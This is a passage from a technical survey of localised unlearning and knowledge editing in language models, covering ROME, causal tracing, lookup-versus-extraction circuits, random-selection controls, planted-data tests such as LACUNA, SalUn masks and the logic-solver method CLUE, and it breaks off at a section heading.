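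$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes the keys the layer receives in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $\hat W$ still maps any key orthogonal to $k_*$ to its old value.

ROME did well on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompts and 96.4% on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which seemed to confirm what causal tracing had found.

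### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

That agreement held for averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalled correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, layer 6 should have been the best layer to edit for facts with a large tracing effect there. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

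The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing did no better where success varied more.

One of these further tests was close to unlearning, because it aimed to lower the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. In that test, tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points to the variance explained across four editing methods. Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise used in causal tracing.

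Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information built up in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers another explanation. It argues that a suitable rank-one edit will exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components, whether or not those layers recall the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best edits at random locations were as effective as training the full model.

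A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. It is also a poor test of unlearning, since the edit may override the original fact without erasing it, leaving the model able to state it when asked in another way.

### One lookup, several ways to read it

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that early MLP layers add many related facts to the hidden state at the subject's last token, and that later attention layers then usually extract the fact the prompt asks for. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL removed about 88% of the related words that could be read from that hidden state, while switching off attention layers removed less than 30%. In 68.2% of the queries, the final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output.

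A team at Google DeepMind found a similar division in Pythia 2.8B, using the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The first two layers combined the parts of each name, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 looked up the athlete, and several attention heads in later layers read off the sport. By layer 6, long before the model produced its answer, a simple classifier could identify the sport with about 90% accuracy.

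In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this division to explain the editing puzzle. They call methods such as causal tracing "output tracing" because these methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. They argue that these rankings favour extraction components, which affect the answer strongly, over lookup components, which are spread across several layers.

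A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose five lookup layers each supply a fifth of the signal for "basketball". Component A turns the signal into an answer for sentence-completion prompts, and component B does so for multiple-choice questions. The table shows the strength of the right answer after different parts are disabled.

| Disabled part | Sentence completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
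| None | 1 | 1 |
| Component A | 0 | 1 |
| One lookup layer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All five lookup layers | 0 | 0 |

If researchers run attribution only on sentence-completion prompts, A scores 1 and each lookup layer scores 0.2. B scores 0 under both noising and denoising because it does nothing on those prompts. A method with a small budget therefore selects A, and the model appears to have forgotten the fact until someone asks a multiple-choice question.

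A user who can choose the prompt can get the fact through either A or B, so the two routes act like inputs to an OR gate. This redundancy is in how the fact is read out. Both routes depend on the same lookup, so removing it disables both, even if no one has found B.

The same reasoning applies if an attacker retrains the model on a few athletes' sports. If unlearning damaged A, this retraining would also bring back the other athletes' sports, because A serves every athlete. If unlearning erased the lookup, relearning one athlete's sport should reveal little about another's.

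Extraction routes in real models may not be independent. In Pythia, several of the important heads get much of their information from one earlier head. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, also found that four kinds of mechanism add up to the right answer, and that most could not produce it alone. On a single prompt, this looks more like an ADDER gate than an OR gate. The argument for editing the lookup still holds as long as the model can retrieve the fact on some other prompt without the blocked component.

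### How Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their sports facts covered 1,567 athletes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism.

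Probes of this kind work only when there are few possible answers, which isn't the case for CounterFact, so the researchers used path patching there. This method corrupts the signal along one path between two components and leaves the other paths intact. They first measured how much each attention head and MLP directly affected the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The components with a large direct effect formed the extraction mechanism. They then corrupted the paths from each MLP to those components and selected the MLPs for which this changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

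The second round still measures an effect on the output, but only the part that passes through the extraction components. So for CounterFact, the difference from output tracing is which paths count.

### The comparison

Each method selected components and then fine-tuned only their weights. Most of the tasks were edits, in which the model had to learn a false answer while keeping its other facts and its general ability. The forget sets were 16 or 64 athletes, all the athletes in one sport, or 16 or 64 CounterFact statements. In one version of the CounterFact task, the model learned 64 edits in four successive batches.

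Guo and colleagues compared the lookup method mainly with causal tracing and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate patching effects. They gave these three methods and a random selection the same number of trainable parameters. They also tested versions restricted to MLPs, a random choice of MLPs, all the MLPs together, and the whole model. The last two had more trainable parameters, but they help show whether the lookup layers are special or whether training any MLPs would be enough.

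On the training prompts, nearly every method made the edits almost perfectly, consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed at most layers. Differences between the methods appeared when the researchers changed the question format.

### Multiple-choice questions

One task was unlearning in the usual sense, with no new answer to learn. The model had to forget which sport basketball players play and retain the facts about other athletes. The forget loss was based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right sport. Once $p$ is close to zero, lowering it further barely changes this loss, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing it down. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

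| Weights updated | Forget set, original prompt | Forget set, multiple choice | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Random selection | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. The model never gave the right sport on the original prompt, but it answered more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The unwanted knowledge was largely intact, and a different prompt could still retrieve it.

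The lookup method did much better than output tracing, but its advantage over updating the whole model is harder to interpret. Training all the MLPs brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, and training the whole model brought it lower. As on WMDP, a score as far below chance as 11.0% isn't evidence that more knowledge is gone. However, the lookup method preserved slightly more of the retain set and of general knowledge than the whole-model update.

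The evidence for editing lookup layers is stronger in the task of changing selected athletes' sports. Only the lookup edits carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions, and they made the model give the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than the other methods did. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally, though the lookup edits did slightly better.

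On CounterFact, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions. They also did best on paraphrases, except in the batch version, where editing randomly selected components did better. Lookup edits had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

### Relearning and probes

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues took models that had learned false sports for selected athletes, retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes, and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

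The toy model predicts this result if retraining repairs a shared extraction route. But in this test, updating the whole model, all the MLPs or either random selection was competitive with updating the lookup layers. The test is therefore stronger evidence against output tracing than for choosing the lookup layers.

Relearning did not separate the methods on the other editing tasks. When every basketball player had been changed to golf, retraining on half of them restored 100% accuracy on the rest after every method, because the model only had to learn that these athletes play basketball. On CounterFact, the attack was too weak, recovering no more than 7% after any method. Trainable prompts, which adjust the numbers fed into the model while leaving its weights alone, mostly failed too. On Gemma-2-9B, however, they recovered over 60% of the athletes' original sports after output tracing, compared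 with less than 40% after lookup edits.

To examine the edited models internally, the researchers trained probes on athletes whose sports had not changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits based on output tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. Lookup edits left the least trace of the original sport, and the new sport appeared in earlier layers and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, however, updating the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs gave results similar to those of lookup edits.

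Part of the difference between early layers follows from the design. An edit can't alter hidden states in layers before the first weight it changes, so a method that edits only late layers leaves the early hidden states unchanged. Probes also helped choose the lookup layers. They do show that the original fact is still present after a late edit, but the multiple-choice and relearning tests are better evidence that someone could extract it.

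### Did output tracing really select extraction?

The explanation depends on which components the rival methods selected. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching covered 50% of the weights in the extraction heads and 60% of those in the extraction MLPs, but only 9.1% of those in the lookup layers. These results fit the explanation well. Causal tracing is less clear, because it covered 30% of the weights in each extraction group and 36.4% of those in the lookup layers.

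A list of trainable weights doesn't show which ones matter, so Guo and colleagues also trained masks that set selected weights to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. They limited each mask to about 6 million weights and counted how many were in each part of the model.

| Method | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
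| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Whole model | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Guo and colleagues read these figures as evidence that output tracing and the whole-model update concentrate on extraction. The figures for the heads support this for attribution patching and the whole-model update, but the differences between the two groups of MLPs are small. Causal tracing masked a smaller share of the extraction heads than of the lookup MLPs, so concentration on extraction may not fully explain its poor results.

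The masks also made it possible to compare methods when each removed the same number of weights. Masks based on output tracing needed far fewer weights than the others to remove the basketball facts on the original prompt, but only the lookup mask also worked on multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, masks of equal size differed little on MMLU and did not differ significantly on paraphrases or similar facts.

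### Facts outside the lookup layers

The lookup method removes the need to find every extraction route, but it assumes that the chosen MLPs hold the only copy of the fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this assumption for newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented film casts, then copied selected fine-tuned weights into the original models, using them only at chosen tokens.

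The model could sometimes name an actor's co-star when the fine-tuned weights were active only while it read the actor's name. In other cases, using them only at the last token before the answer was enough. Using them in both places restored nearly all the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. The last-token route relied partly on MLPs in the final layers that had learned the particular facts. Where either route is sufficient, erasing the early lookup would leave a second copy near the output. Path patching could also classify those late MLPs as extraction components, because they affect the answer directly.

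Attention heads may store facts as well. When attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to that answer in about 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. Guo and colleagues noticed that some heads after layer 2 affected how their models represented an athlete's sport, but left them out because they might have other roles and earlier work had pointed to MLPs. On TOFU, *AI Engram* (2026) found that a method restricted to attention's query and key matrices and the MLPs' gate matrices did as well overall as one applied to every layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The method achieved almost no unlearning when it excluded those matrices.

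Finding the lookup layers also took manual work, because the researchers had to judge where probe accuracy rose sharply or set a cutoff for path patching. Both procedures used short prompts with short answers, and nobody has shown that they would find the lookup for a chapter of a novel or a laboratory protocol. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localisation beats random selection mainly for factual knowledge in MLPs, and may help less with skills that depend on attention. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) used planted facts and found that even when researchers know where a fact is stored, that may not be the best place to intervene.

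Most of the tests, including relearning, also used edits, which replace the old answer with a new one. Teaching a model that a basketball player plays golf gives it an answer that can compete with the original, whereas a model retrained without the forget set would have neither. Guo and colleagues did not compare their models with retrained ones, and the only task they ran without a replacement answer covered a single category of fact.

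## Tests with a known storage region and with random selection

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model hold a given fact. Researchers can get around this by training a new fact into weights they choose, or by comparing the weights a method selects with weights picked at random. In both kinds of test, choosing the right weights has often mattered less than researchers assume when they use localised unlearning.

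### Can attribution find planted text?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran an early test with a known storage region. They used language models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became well known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in the MLPs and fine-tuned only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each attribution method could identify the neurons those vectors belonged to.

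The researchers compared five methods. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures the rise in the loss. Integrated gradients is the technique DEPN uses. Activations multiplies the strength of a neuron's response by the length of its value vector. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on shrinking networks, train a mask over all the neurons together to find a small set that can still reproduce the sentence. The table shows the percentage of planted neurons each method found in Pythia 2.8B when it could select as many neurons as the researchers had planted.

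| Method | 1% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 48.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Zero-out | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| Activations | 7.8 | 21.6 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every method did far better than chance, but even the best missed more than half of the neurons. The two that trained a mask over all the neurons found at least twice as many as the others. One-at-a-time scores can miss redundant neurons, as in the OR gate, but they also work poorly when thousands of neurons each contribute a small share.

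Chang and colleagues also tested passages that models had memorised during pretraining, for which the storage location was unknown. They switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model could still recite the passage. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made Pythia 6.9B forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. However, with all the methods it was hard to erase one passage without damaging the model's memory of others.

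Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of fine-tuning them because Hase and colleagues had shown that an edit made with gradients can succeed even when the localisation is poor. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the weights they select, so their success may depend little on which weights they select.

### Scored value vectors against random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this on TOFU in 2025, with 10% of the authors as the forget set. They used three methods to select 10% of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, then trained the selected vectors with NPO. The methods were Activations; WAGLE, with its weight scores averaged over each vector; and MemFlex, which selects a vector if its forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from its retain gradient. For comparison, the researchers trained random selections of the same size.

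Comparing methods at a single stopping point can be misleading, since one may have forgotten more and another retained more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original model, $\theta_o$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_u$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, from untouched to thoroughly unlearned. These models were scored in two ways.

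The first score, AUES, uses extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word:

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min_k\{k : \text{the model completes } y \text{ correctly from token } k\}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer $y$ in tokens. If the model needs the first quarter of the answer, ES is about 0.75. Forgetting is one minus the average ES on the forget set, and retention is the average ES on the retain set. AUES is the area under the curve that plots one against the other, so a method scores well if retention stays high as forgetting increases.

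The second score, MU95, is TOFU's forget quality when model utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. It is on a logarithmic scale, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Selection | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random (mean of three) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
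| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection had the best score in all four columns. Its lead over WAGLE on Llama's AUES was 0.004, less than the spread between random runs, but its leads on OLMo's AUES were much larger. None of the selections came close to matching a retrained model. A p-value of 0.05 would be −1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the best MU95 in the table is −14.13.

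WAGLE was at a disadvantage here, since Jia and colleagues designed it for single weights and much larger masks. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried it on single weights, with 80% of them selected. Selecting a random 80% still gave a slightly higher AUES and a better MU95. In Jia and colleagues' tests, random masks had led to slightly less forgetting than WAGLE's. A difference in training may explain part of the disagreement. Jia and colleagues included a retain loss, whereas Lee and colleagues say in a preprint that they leave out retain data during unlearning because it may be unavailable in practice and would obscure the effect of the forget loss.

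### Unlearning with the location known in advance

Random selection might have won because the three methods were bad at finding the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in a region they had chosen:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This model had never seen the forget set, so it served as the standard for successful unlearning.
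2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region and trained the model on the forget set, updating only that region.
3. They picked another random 10% from outside the target region. Starting from the model produced in step 2, they ran unlearning twice, updating only the target region in one run and only the random region in the other.

Unlearning in the target region simulates using a perfect attribution method. The researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds and four forget losses: weighted gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and DPO, a preference loss that favors a refusal over the original answer.

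| Loss and model | AUES, random | AUES, target | p | MU95, random | MU95, target | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ascent, Llama | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| Weighted ascent, OLMo | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
| NPO, Llama | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| NPO, OLMo | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, Llama | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
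| DPO, OLMo | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| RMU, Llama | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
| RMU, OLMo | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The target region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance, and every p-value was above 0.3. This doesn't prove that the regions are equally good, because the tests could have missed a modest advantage. With NPO on Llama, for example, MU95 was 0.89 higher in the target region, but scores varied by 1.4 to 1.9 between seeds. A large and general advantage is unlikely, though, because the differences went in both directions.

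The losses might explain this result, because three of the four depend only on the model's final output, which many different weight settings can produce. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective on Llama, training each region to make the MLP outputs in every layer match those of the model from step 1. The random region reproduced these outputs about as well as the target region did.

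### Many places to edit do not mean many copies

Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning may not depend on one particular set of weights. Their result does not imply that the model stores each fact in many places, because training on the forget set changed only the target region and so left no second copy in the random region to remove. When unlearning updated only the random region, every weight changed by that training kept its trained value. The updates to the random region must therefore have offset the effect of those weights.

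A toy MLP with two neurons shows how this works. Its output is $m_1v_1+m_2v_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the neurons' responses to a prompt, and the value vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are single numbers. At first, $v_1=0.1$ and $v_2=0.3$. Planting a fact raises $v_1$ to 0.6. Unlearning in the target region returns $v_1$ to 0.1, while unlearning in the other region leaves $v_1$ at 0.6 and lowers $v_2$ to −0.7.

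| State of the model | Training question ($m_1=2$, $m_2=1$) | Reworded question ($m_1=2$, $m_2=0.2$) | Unrelated prompt ($m_1=0$, $m_2=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| After planting | 1.50 | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| Target region edited | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Other region edited | 0.50 | 1.06 | −0.70 |

Both edits work perfectly on the training question. On the reworded question, the second neuron responds weakly and cancels only a fifth of the planted signal, and it also disturbs the unrelated prompt. A real layer has thousands of value vectors, so training can find a combination that offsets the fact on many wordings and does little harm elsewhere. But the planted weights remain, and a later change to the offsetting weights could expose them.

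Lee and colleagues did not test for redundant storage, which is different from having many possible edit sites. A fact can have many such sites even if it is stored only once, as in the toy model. When a fact is stored twice, there can still be a single convenient place to edit it, such as the component after an OR gate.

AUES and MU95 are both based on the model's outputs, so neither can show whether an edit erased knowledge or only cancelled its effect. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified value-like vectors that encode particular concepts. They reported that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge. A relearning test might also have distinguished between Lee and colleagues' two regions, as it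 distinguished some of the lookup edits from those guided by output tracing.

### Planted personal data under attack

*LACUNA* combines a known storage region with an attack. It trained 1B and 7B OLMo models on ordinary pretraining text mixed with the invented details of 1,200 people, divided into six groups. The pretraining text updated all the weights, but each group's details updated only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

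They then checked whether unlearning changed the weights that held the forget set. They measured this with an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right region shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, scored about 0.50, which is chance. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, reached at most 0.516. OracleGrad, which is given the correct mask, scored about 0.91.

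In the attack, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details that it had memorised. They then questioned it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked least, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked large parts of the forget set. SimNPO was in between, but matched OracleGrad on phone and driver's licence numbers.

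Incomplete forgetting may explain some of SimNPO's leaks. Before the attack, the 1B model still got 17.7% of the email tokens right with SimNPO, compared with 1.6% with OracleGrad. On driver's licences, where the two methods resisted the attack equally, the figures were 0.9% and 0.1%. The comparison with MemFlex is more informative because, before the attack, the 7B model got 1.6% of the email tokens right with either MemFlex or OracleGrad, so nothing in the outputs showed that one method would be easier to reverse.

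These results suggest that editing the storage region can make unlearning more durable, which Lee and colleagues' scores could not have shown. But OracleGrad also uses a different loss from the other methods, and *LACUNA* does not test it with a random mask, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the location of the edits.

### Replacing SalUn's mask with a random one

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, did run the random control, and they looked inside the model as well as at its output. They worked with ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They tried to make the classifiers forget one whole class using SalUn's method of training on random wrong labels.

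The July 2026 study compared SalUn's mask, a random mask with the same number of weights, and no mask. The starting model, loss, learning rate and training schedule were the same in all three, so only the choice of weights differed. Habbati and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten classes per dataset with three random seeds.

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three conditions. Two tests checked whether the class could still be recognised from the network's internal features. The first was a linear probe trained on those features. The second, prototype recovery, averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and checks whether other images of that class lie closer to this average than to the averages of other classes. The table gives prototype recovery in per cent.

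| Condition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was about 52 points easier to recover than from a retrained network, whichever mask the researchers used. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they also ran equivalence tests to check whether the difference between two conditions was reliably smaller than a margin of 5 percentage points. All three pairs of conditions passed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was too noisy to show whether the conditions were equivalent, and even the retrained network gave a similar score.

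The linear probe gave equivalent results for the different masks on both datasets, but the 5-point margin for equivalence was wide. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% in the retrained network, so the margin was nearly as large as the gap between them. The measured differences between masks were at most 0.6 points, much smaller than either the margin or the gap.

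### Gradient concentration and its limits

Habbati and colleagues explain the result by where the gradient is largest. On CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four blocks and its final classifier held about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss before any masking. A random half of the weights includes about half of those late weights, so training with either mask acts mostly on the same part of the network. A layer-by-layer comparison with the original model confirmed this, with the early layers staying much the same in all three conditions and the final block changing most.

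SalUn's masks also depended little on the class being forgotten. The overlap between two masks is the number of weights they share divided by the number selected by at least one of them. Two random masks that each select half of the weights have an expected overlap of one third. On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes had an overlap of 0.397, and a class's mask had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from the retain set. SalUn mostly selected weights that had large gradients regardless of which images were used.

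A further experiment weakened the explanation. Habbati and colleagues froze the final block and the classifier, which hold most of the gradient, and trained only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and the linear probe still recognised the class about as well as after SalUn. Concentrating the update in the late layers therefore isn't necessary for the model to stop giving the forgotten label. It did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, which was 59.0% after the early-layer update and 25.5% after SalUn. Whichever layers they trained, a loss on the output labels left the class easy to separate from the others.

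These findings don't overturn the earlier results in SalUn's favour, which came from different set-ups. Fan and colleagues used a random sample of images from every class as the forget set, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset the selected weights before finetuning. Resetting erases what the weights stored, so the choice of weights may matter more than it does when training can compensate for a poor choice.

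### What these tests leave open for language models

Facts learned in pretraining may not behave like planted ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models in which training updated every weight. They chose a 10% region because it was large enough to learn the forget set and small enough to count as local. *LACUNA* also needed sufficiently large regions, since its models memorised too little when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

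Lee and colleagues also drew both regions at random from the whole model, so the random region had value vectors in every layer alongside those of the target region and was well placed to offset them. The experiment shows that the exact choice of vectors within a layer may matter little. It does not compare different groups of layers, so it does not contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that edits to lookup layers carry over better to new question formats.

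The experiment covers only value vectors, so it leaves out attention heads and the weights that determine when a neuron responds. In the toy model, unlearning could have removed the planted signal by stopping the first neuron from responding to the question, without changing either value vector.

Lee and colleagues compared three methods with random selection, none of which traces circuits. Their result is evidence against scores from gradients and activations, but it can't show whether circuit tracing would have found better weights. MANSU, a circuit-based unlearning method, has a random-circuit control.

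*Navigating by Old Maps* gives a reason to expect problems with circuits too. The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on several tasks and traced the circuits repeatedly during training. The important connections shifted, especially in attention, even on a task the model could already do with over 85% accuracy. A circuit found before training may therefore miss components that become important later. These were ordinary fine-tuning tasks, so the results don't show how much a circuit changes when the aim is to remove a fact.

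## Forget and retain circuits solved as a logic problem: CLUE

Researchers who knew which parts of a circuit formed OR gates could switch off every input to each one. *CLUE* (September 2025) builds this idea into an unlearning method. It comes from the group behind an earlier paper, in which Chen and colleagues divided circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates and proposed using a logic solver to check whether one model can meet the demands of two tasks at once.

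CLUE sorts the parts of a model into three main groups. Forget neurons matter only to the forget set, retain neurons only to the retain set, and conflict neurons to both. "Neuron" here means a whole component, such as an MLP or one attention head's query matrix, and can cover millions of weights. The conference slides for *CLUE* call these components nodes.

### From two circuits to one formula

CLUE first uses Edge Pruning to find two circuits, one for the model's answers on the forget set and one for its answers on the retain set. It then labels the gates by comparing noising with denoising.

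CLUE then turns both circuits into a formula in which every component is either 1 (keep it) or 0 (edit it). An ADDER gate doesn't fit this binary form because its output has more than two levels. CLUE therefore treats it as an OR gate in the forget circuit, where every contribution must be removed, and as an AND gate in the retain circuit, where every contribution must be kept.

This choice makes it harmless for the search to mislabel an OR input in the forget circuit as an ADDER input, because CLUE still requires its removal. Mislabelling an ADDER input as an AND input is more serious, because the solver may then leave it in place.

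The formula is in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause offers alternatives, of which at least one must hold. With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not", the whole formula is

$$\Phi=\Phi_f\wedge\Phi_r\wedge\neg F\wedge R$$

Here $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ describe the gates of the forget and retain circuits, and $F$ and $R$ are the circuits' outputs. The last two terms require the forget output to be off and the retain output to be on.

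A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make every clause true. It tries a value, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction, recording the cause to avoid repeating it. If no complete solution exists, CLUE looks for the partial solution with the fewest conflict neurons.

### A worked example

Suppose the forget output is A OR B, and the retain output is A AND E. The table lists all the clauses, with $\lor$ for "or".

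| Clause | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg F$ | The forget output must be off | F = 0 |
| $\neg A\lor F$ | If A is on, F is on | A = 0 |
| $\neg B\lor F$ | If B is on, F is on | B = 0 |
| $A\lor B\lor\neg F$ | F is on only if A or B is on | Already true |
| $R$ | The retain output must be on | R = 1 |
| $A\lor\neg R$ | R is on only if A is on | A = 1 |
| $E\lor\neg R$ | R is on only if E is on | E = 1 |
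| $\neg A\lor\neg E\lor R$ | If A and E are both on, R is on | Already true |

B must be 0, so it is a forget neuron. E must be 1, so it is a retain neuron. A would have to be 0 and 1 at once, which makes it a conflict neuron.

Unlearning has to switch off every input to an OR gate, but only one input to an AND gate. This follows from the clauses in *CLUE* and from its appendix, although the introduction suggests that editing just one of a group of neurons might be enough at an OR gate.

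If the forget output is instead A AND B and the retain output is A OR B, the conflict disappears. Editing either A or B blocks the forget output, and the other keeps the retain output on. The solver can choose either one, so being a "forget neuron" isn't always a fixed property of a component.

The clauses also constrain the components that feed a gate. Suppose another component, C, receives A OR B and passes the signal to the forget output. Editing C alone would suppress the answer but leave both pathways intact. But in CLUE's formula, C can be 0 only if A and B are also 0, so all three have to change.

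### When the search misses a pathway

The solver works only with components that the circuit search has found. A small, faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, so the search could easily leave out B. Denoising should recover B if it is active, but both searches could miss a dormant backup.

| Inputs found in the forget circuit | A | B | E | Route left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
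| A and B | conflict | forget | retain | none |
| A only | conflict | safe | retain | B |
| B only | retain | forget | retain | A |

CLUE treats any component absent from the formula as safe and does not edit it. If the search misses B, CLUE leaves out the one component it could have edited without harming the retain task. It concentrates its edits on A, which the retain task needs, and even switching A off completely would leave the answer available through B.

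If the search misses A in the forget circuit, the error is harder to notice. The formula then has a solution with no conflict, because B can be 0 while A and E stay at 1. A lack of conflicts can therefore mean either that the two circuits are separate or that the search missed a shared pathway.

The answer might still disappear during training. The forget loss depends on the whole model's output, so training can suppress the answer by changing other selected components further downstream. The missed pathway would remain upstream. A relearning test might reveal it, but CLUE doesn't include one in its main experiments or appendices.

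### Two stages of fine-tuning

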